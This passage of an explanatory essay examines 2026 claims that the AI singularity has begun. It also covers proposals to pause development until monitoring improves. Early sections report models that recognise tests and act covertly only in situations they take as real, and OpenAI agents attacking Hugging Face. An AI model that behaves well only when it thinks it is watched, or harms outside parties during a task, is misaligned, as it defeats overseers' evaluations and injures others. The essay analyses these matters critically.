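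Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but acts covertly in 2 percent of the situations it takes to be real. Its measured rate of covert action will be 0.4 percent, a fifth of the true rate. The researchers could detect this problem because the models wrote "this may be a test" in their reasoning. If models stop writing this, the problem could continue unseen. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects models to become more aware of tests and current auditing methods to work less well.

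### Nine days in July

In practice, monitoring can fail for more mundane reasons. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, from 11 to 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *Incident Technical Report* of August 2026.

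A delay of nine days is also what one would expect if nobody was looking at the right records, as with Wiener's bottle factory, so it doesn't show that the agents were too clever for people to monitor. By September OpenAI had begun monitoring the full record of Astra's internal work, including its reasoning, which should shorten such delays. But shorter delays would have helped little if the harm had been irreversible. Common Dreams quoted Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, as saying that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. He has a commercial interest in openness, but in this case an outsider did raise the alarm.

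### Proposals to wait for better monitoring

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies tie further progress to their ability to monitor it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The score OpenAI reports is the logarithm of perplexity, the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. The Free Press Journal lists what OpenAI saw as the score fell. The middle column converts each score into a typical value of p, assuming natural logarithms.

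| Log-perplexity | Typical p | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful chains of thought (GPT-4) |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a "concrete milestone", such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not name the first limit or give a date for it. The table shows scores at which abilities appeared, but none at which monitoring failed.

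PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy, and that Microsoft's AI chief says different companies' scores aren't directly comparable. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether people can read a model's reasoning, which matters most for monitoring. Two models could predict text equally well even if one reasoned in plain English and the other in numbers that nobody can read.

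*People must remain in control of the future*, a 30 November statement by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) gives the reasoning that even a perfectly aligned system, one that wants what people want, could end up beyond human control if it were sufficiently more capable than people. The conditions for passing the first limit should focus on how well people can monitor the systems, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable.

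However, perplexity is a poor measure of a system's lead over people. Language models have been better than people at predicting the next piece of text for years, and people have continued to supervise them. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, makes the more obvious complaint that Altman runs one of the companies setting the pace of AI development. OpenAI can answer that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it calls a "real competitive cost".

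On the same day, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although some reports made Anthropic's measures sound like a halt. He may extend the delay if safety work falls short. Its main purpose, as quoted by Landymore, is to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment", and Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models.

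Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. If each model took 60 days to produce its successor, the wait would lengthen the cycle by 23 percent. If the cycle shrank to two days, the wait would make it eight times as long, so the rule would slow an intelligence explosion proportionally more as the explosion sped up. The wait is also longer than OpenAI took to trace the July attack. But the extra time helps only if the model misbehaves detectably during those two weeks, and a model that recognises tests could behave well throughout.

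## Claims that the singularity has already begun

Several technology executives have said that the singularity has already begun. Sam Altman was the first, writing in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that people were "past the event horizon" and that the takeoff had started. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole beyond which nothing can return, so the phrase suggests a change that nobody can undo.

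The rest of the essay is much calmer. Altman wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit", because people marvel at each new ability, get used to it and then expect it. He predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes. As evidence of a takeoff, he wrote that scientists already reported being two or three times as productive with AI, and that AI tools would help people build better AI. He conceded that this was different from a system rewriting its own code with no help, but by calling it a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" he assumed that it would develop into the full version.

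Fortune (2025) reported a heated debate on social media. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz thanked Altman for setting out his views, then accused him of trying to convince people that everything would be fine when by default it wouldn't be.

### Musk, Hassabis and Altman in 2026

Elon Musk wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the singularity" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Welcome to the singularity*). On 22 July he posted just five words, "We are in the Singularity", without defining the term. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he was replying to someone else's post about recent advances, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) reproduces Musk's post with its date, which is three days before the publication of a remark by Altman that some reports describe Musk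 as agreeing with.

Demis Hassabis was more cautious. He used his line more than once, which is why reports of it conflict: Kahn places it on a Stanford podcast, and Shivam places it after Google's I/O conference on 20 May. He first said it on Tuesday 19 May, when he closed Google's presentation in Mountain View with "We're at the foothills of the singularity". *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he had debated beforehand whether to say it. He later told a Stanford audience that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills at the time of his talk, according to a page that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) dates to 18 June.

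Hassabis's foothills metaphor implies that the singularity itself is still to come. La Gaceta's *Cómo piensa Demis Hassabis* reports another conversation at the Google conference, in which he said that full AGI was a very few years away and that nobody could predict with certainty what would follow it. He expected fast but gradual improvement, not the arrival of a superintelligence on a single day. He also proposed testing for AGI by giving a model only what people knew in 1901 and seeing whether it could work out what Einstein published in 1905. This standard is unusually clear, though someone would have to make sure that the training data contained nothing written after 1901.

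Altman's second declaration got far more attention than his first. "We're now, like, in the singularity," he said in an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July, days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) interprets this as a claim that AI can now improve itself, but he doesn't say so in the remarks it quotes. He recalled that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way", predicted that it would be hugely positive, and called some rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying".

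### Stripe's first of January

In a letter to Stripe's investors on 19 August, its founders, Patrick and John Collison, and a colleague wrote that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). They called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked. They based the decision on a large break in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people were starting companies. Stripe can see such an increase early because it processes payments for more than five million businesses.

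The word "decided" shows that the Collisons were adopting an assumption for planning their business, and they chose a conveniently round date. Kahn quotes them as announcing that "the world had entered the singularity" on 1 January, which presents the assumption as a discovery.

The Collisons had already been using the date for months. On 30 April, Patrick Collison told the audience of Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman* that it was day 120 of the singularity. His guests, both technology investors, now work at Meta. Friedman agreed that the singularity had begun, but called this "the slow part", because people at AI companies still have to make decisions, hold meetings and sleep. He expected progress to accelerate sharply once machines took over that work. Gross said that nobody really knows what a singularity is, and that he couldn't tell whether this one would raise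 or lower prices.

Stripe gave Kahn some of the figures behind the decision. The number of companies incorporated in Delaware through its Atlas service more than doubled. New sign-ups to Stripe rose 50 percent in a year, the biggest jump ever. The median new customer of 2026 was earning 50 percent more than the median new customer of 2025 had at the same stage. If the extra firms were mostly hobbies, median earnings should have fallen.

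But a doubling at Atlas means a much smaller rise in new companies overall. Atlas now handles over a quarter of all Delaware incorporations. If it went from 13 incorporations a day to 26 while all other providers together stayed at 74, the total would rise from 87 to 100, or 15 percent. The rise would be smaller if some of Atlas's new customers would otherwise have used another provider. Kahn cites a national figure of similar size from the Nasdaq Economic Institute, which found a 20 percent rise in one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones. The institute attributes the rise to AI tools that do work a founder would once have hired someone to do.

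The growth in new companies looks like rapid adoption of a useful tool, which can look just like runaway growth early on. OpenRouter, a company Stripe was buying, passes developers' requests to whichever AI model suits them. The amount of text it handles had grown by 9 percent a week in 2026, doubling every eight weeks. If a product's share of its market grew at that rate from 1 percent, it would reach 100 percent in about a year, and the product's growth would then have to slow. To show an intelligence explosion, Stripe would need evidence that each improvement in AI was making the next one easier, and counts of new companies don't measure that.

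MBI Deep Dives' *Stripe’s “Singularity” and the Divergence from Adyen* objects that a singularity should bring real economic growth of at least 5 percent a year, whereas the Congressional Budget Office forecasts less than 2 percent for the United States. This test may be too strict for the first year, since electrification took decades to show up in productivity. A stronger objection is that Stripe has an unusual number of AI start-ups among its customers. Its net revenue grew 41 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 21 percent for Adyen, a European rival that serves more established merchants. The Collisons concede part of this, writing that innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe.

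They also had practical reasons to raise the subject. They were announcing the purchase of OpenRouter. In *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun*, Primack and Lawler (2026) put the price at more than $8 billion. They also argued that a private company could steer better through "the vicissitudes of the singularity", which helped justify to shareholders the decision not to list on the stock market. Still, they probably believe the claim sincerely, since they are spending billions on the strength of it.

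### Clark's lecture to the IMF

Jack Clark of Anthropic made the fullest case that the singularity has begun, in a lecture on 17 October 2026 at the International Monetary Fund's annual meetings in Bangkok. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) describes the singularity as AI speeding up scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. Clark said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

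Clark started from the long decline in research productivity, which Thorstad had used as an argument against an explosion. He argued that AI could reverse this by doing some of the researchers' work, as it already does for programmers. Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He gave examples from three other fields:

- In mathematics, AI systems have proposed solutions to famous open problems, often supplying the core insight.
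- In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to identify possible drugs, and some drugs that AI largely designed are already in trials.
- In robotics, AI systems increasingly operate laboratory equipment remotely, which could automate experiments on batteries and other materials.

Mathematics is his best example. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 model helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about which polynomial functions can be run backwards. In October, OpenAI published 722 papers on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. In this one field, people are having trouble keeping up, which is what Clark's definition requires, but they can still check the results one at a time, and a computer can check some automatically. According to TechCentral, more than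 3,300 researchers have signed a declaration warning against announcing such results in press releases or blog posts instead of through peer review.

The biological examples are weaker evidence of a general speed-up, because finding a possible drug is only the first step. If finding the drug takes two years and testing it takes eight, a machine that found it instantly would shorten the whole process by a fifth. Robots could speed up the laboratory work, but doctors would still have to wait to see what happens to patients. Clark called the year's results the "first signs that AI systems may be capable of doing science at the frontier", which is a good description but a much weaker claim than his statement that the singularity is here.

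He also presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*. That is growth of 43 percent in four years, or 9.4 percent a year, which would be astonishing in a rich country. The scenario, which Clark called "singularity-esque", is still far from a singularity in the economic sense. Output would take almost eight years to double, whereas another jump like those Robin Hanson found in economic history would cut the doubling time to a week or two.

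Anthropic sells the technology that Clark was describing, and it was preparing to sell shares. Clark promised growth, but on a panel the day before he also called for regulation and compared AI development to Formula 1 racing at night, perhaps without brakes, as KSAT's *IMF-World Bank meetings focus on global risks and potential benefits of AI* (2026) reports. He also acknowledged in his newsletter that he both narrates what is happening in AI and helps make it happen.

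### Has self-improvement started, and has control slipped?

When a reporter asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, whether he thought the singularity had arrived, he replied, "No, and nor does Altman." Shivam explains that Altman had recently forecast that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If AI is not yet doing that much of the research, it can't already be running the process by itself. This is a good argument against the claim that a full intelligence explosion is under way, but Altman had claimed only an early form of one.

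Roman Yampolskiy doubts that people can ever fully monitor advanced AI, but he said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Nick Bostrom saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but thought that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning on the job. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes him comparing them to a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

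The investor Steven Boykey Sidley told TechCentral that self-improvement had begun, because Claude would design and write its own next version, with people playing only a minor role. TechCentral points out that this was a forecast. Anthropic had said that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's new code, but designing a successor also means choosing its structure, its training data and the tests it must pass. METR later found that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's speed-up, which supports Sidley's claim, but also that researchers mostly used the AI as an assistant.

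James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, agreed with Altman because he thought the Hugging Face attack showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group replied that losing control is only part of a singularity. He said the machines would also have to set their own goals and be able to sustain themselves, whereas OpenAI's agents were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

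Jackson is right that control came back, but Barrat's argument doesn't require the machines to have goals of their own. Knight Capital's trading software had none when it ran out of control for 45 minutes in 2012. But if a temporary loss of control is enough, Barrat's argument would count that incident as part of the singularity, which would have begun by 2012.

Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, blamed the attack on incompetence, because engineers routinely build sealed test environments that work. He also says in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that people have used tools to make better tools since the age of flint. That is true, but people had to think of every improvement to a flint axe themselves. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, also reject Altman's claim. The Week reports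 their argument that human and machine intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. David Chalmers had already allowed for this unevenness when he argued that an intelligence explosion needs only one self-amplifying ability.

### Could anyone tell from the inside?

Bostrom compared the present to falling into a black hole. Someone who falls past the event horizon can never return, yet everything around her seems the same as before. If the comparison is fair, neither ordinary daily life nor a sense of living through a historic moment is evidence of whether Altman is right. An astronaut who knows the mass of the black hole can calculate when she will cross the horizon, but nobody has an equivalent formula for AI.

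Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, warned against trusting how the curve looks, because every point on an exponential looks like a critical moment to the people living through it. Hofstadter rejected Kurzweil's "knee" for much the same reason. Altman had made the same observation in his essay, where he described progress as "one smooth curve". His announcement a year later that "this is the moment" is inconsistent with that description, since a smooth curve has no such moment.

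A real acceleration can also stop. According to figures from Forbes that Shivam quotes, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next leading model followed 186 days later, and the one after that needed only 73. Each gap was about two-fifths of the one before. If that ratio had held, the company would have released infinitely many models within the next seven weeks. Instead, the gaps in 2026 averaged about 60 days.

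Benjamin Rosman, who directs an AI institute at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg, accepts recursive self-improvement as the test, but would not say confidently that the singularity had begun. He told TechCentral that much of the evidence will at first be inside the companies, "so we will partly depend on what they disclose". Altman and Clark have seen models that their critics haven't, and may know something important. The critics can find out only when a company chooses to publish or when a victim such as Hugging Face goes public first.

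### From an event to a period

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. The complaint was fair to Musk and to Altman's podcast remark, but Clark, who spoke later, did define it. Marcus also wrote that "no matter how you slice it, we just are not actually there yet". That can't be right if the term has no settled meaning, because under Altman's bit-by-bit version the singularity could well have started. Marcus uses the term for a step beyond AGI, and in his view AGI would already have to write Oscar-worthy screenplays and make Nobel-worthy discoveries. He doubts that the singularity will come this decade.

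Good and Vinge wrote about a runaway process and a limit on prediction, and neither thought this had happened yet. The people who said in 2025 and 2026 that the singularity had begun mostly meant a gradual period that is already under way. The table shows what each of them still expects to happen.

| Speaker | Already under way | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, June 2025 | AI helps people build better AI | Superintelligence |
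| Friedman, April 2026 | AI improves, at the pace of human researchers | Self-improvement without people |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | The approach to the singularity | Full AGI, and a future nobody can predict |
| Stripe, August 2026 | A break in business trends | AI agents that buy and sell for themselves |
| Clark, October 2026 | AI contributes to frontier research | Faster progress across all of science |

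Much of the last column is what earlier writers meant by the singularity or expected to set it off.

There is a reasonable case for using "singularity" in the looser sense, to mean a whole period. Historians say that the Industrial Revolution lasted for decades, without an exact start date, and if AI transforms the world in the same way, people will need a name for that period too. But the historian Arnold Toynbee popularised the phrase "Industrial Revolution" in the 1880s, when he could already see what it had led to, whereas someone who names such a period in its first year is predicting the rest of it.

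The looser sense also omits Vinge's claim that people cannot predict what happens after the singularity. In his 2025 essay, Altman forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and that year's results in mathematics suggest he was right. His success is evidence that a singularity in Vinge's sense has not begun.

The looser claim is hard to falsify. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that if the change is gradual, people can treat each new ability as another sign that the singularity has arrived. A slow year would not count against the claim either, since Friedman has already called the present the slow part. The claim also can't be compared with older forecasts, because someone who says the singularity began in 2026 and someone who expects it in 2045 may be describing the beginning and end of the same process.

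The term "superintelligence" is also now used much more loosely than Bostrom defined it. Clark spoke in Bangkok of "the literal superintelligence I work on at my day job". At the same meetings, an American Treasury official said that Washington now calls AI "super intelligence" and wanted the IMF's steering committee to adopt the name, according to The Business Times' *AI risks may exceed opportunities without safeguards and ethical framework*.

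Crowcroft thinks that Musk, OpenAI and Anthropic are talking nonsense "just to keep the hype afloat". All of the speakers have a financial stake in AI, which is a good reason to check their evidence but doesn't show that they are wrong. Nor does that stake predict what they will say. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia earns enormous sums from AI chips, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, yet The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

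The definition affects what governments can regulate. In July, more than 1,100 researchers, many of them at the leading AI companies, asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research starts to compound faster than institutions can track. A government could write that condition into law and appoint inspectors to look for it, which it could not do for a singularity that has already begun and that nobody can date.
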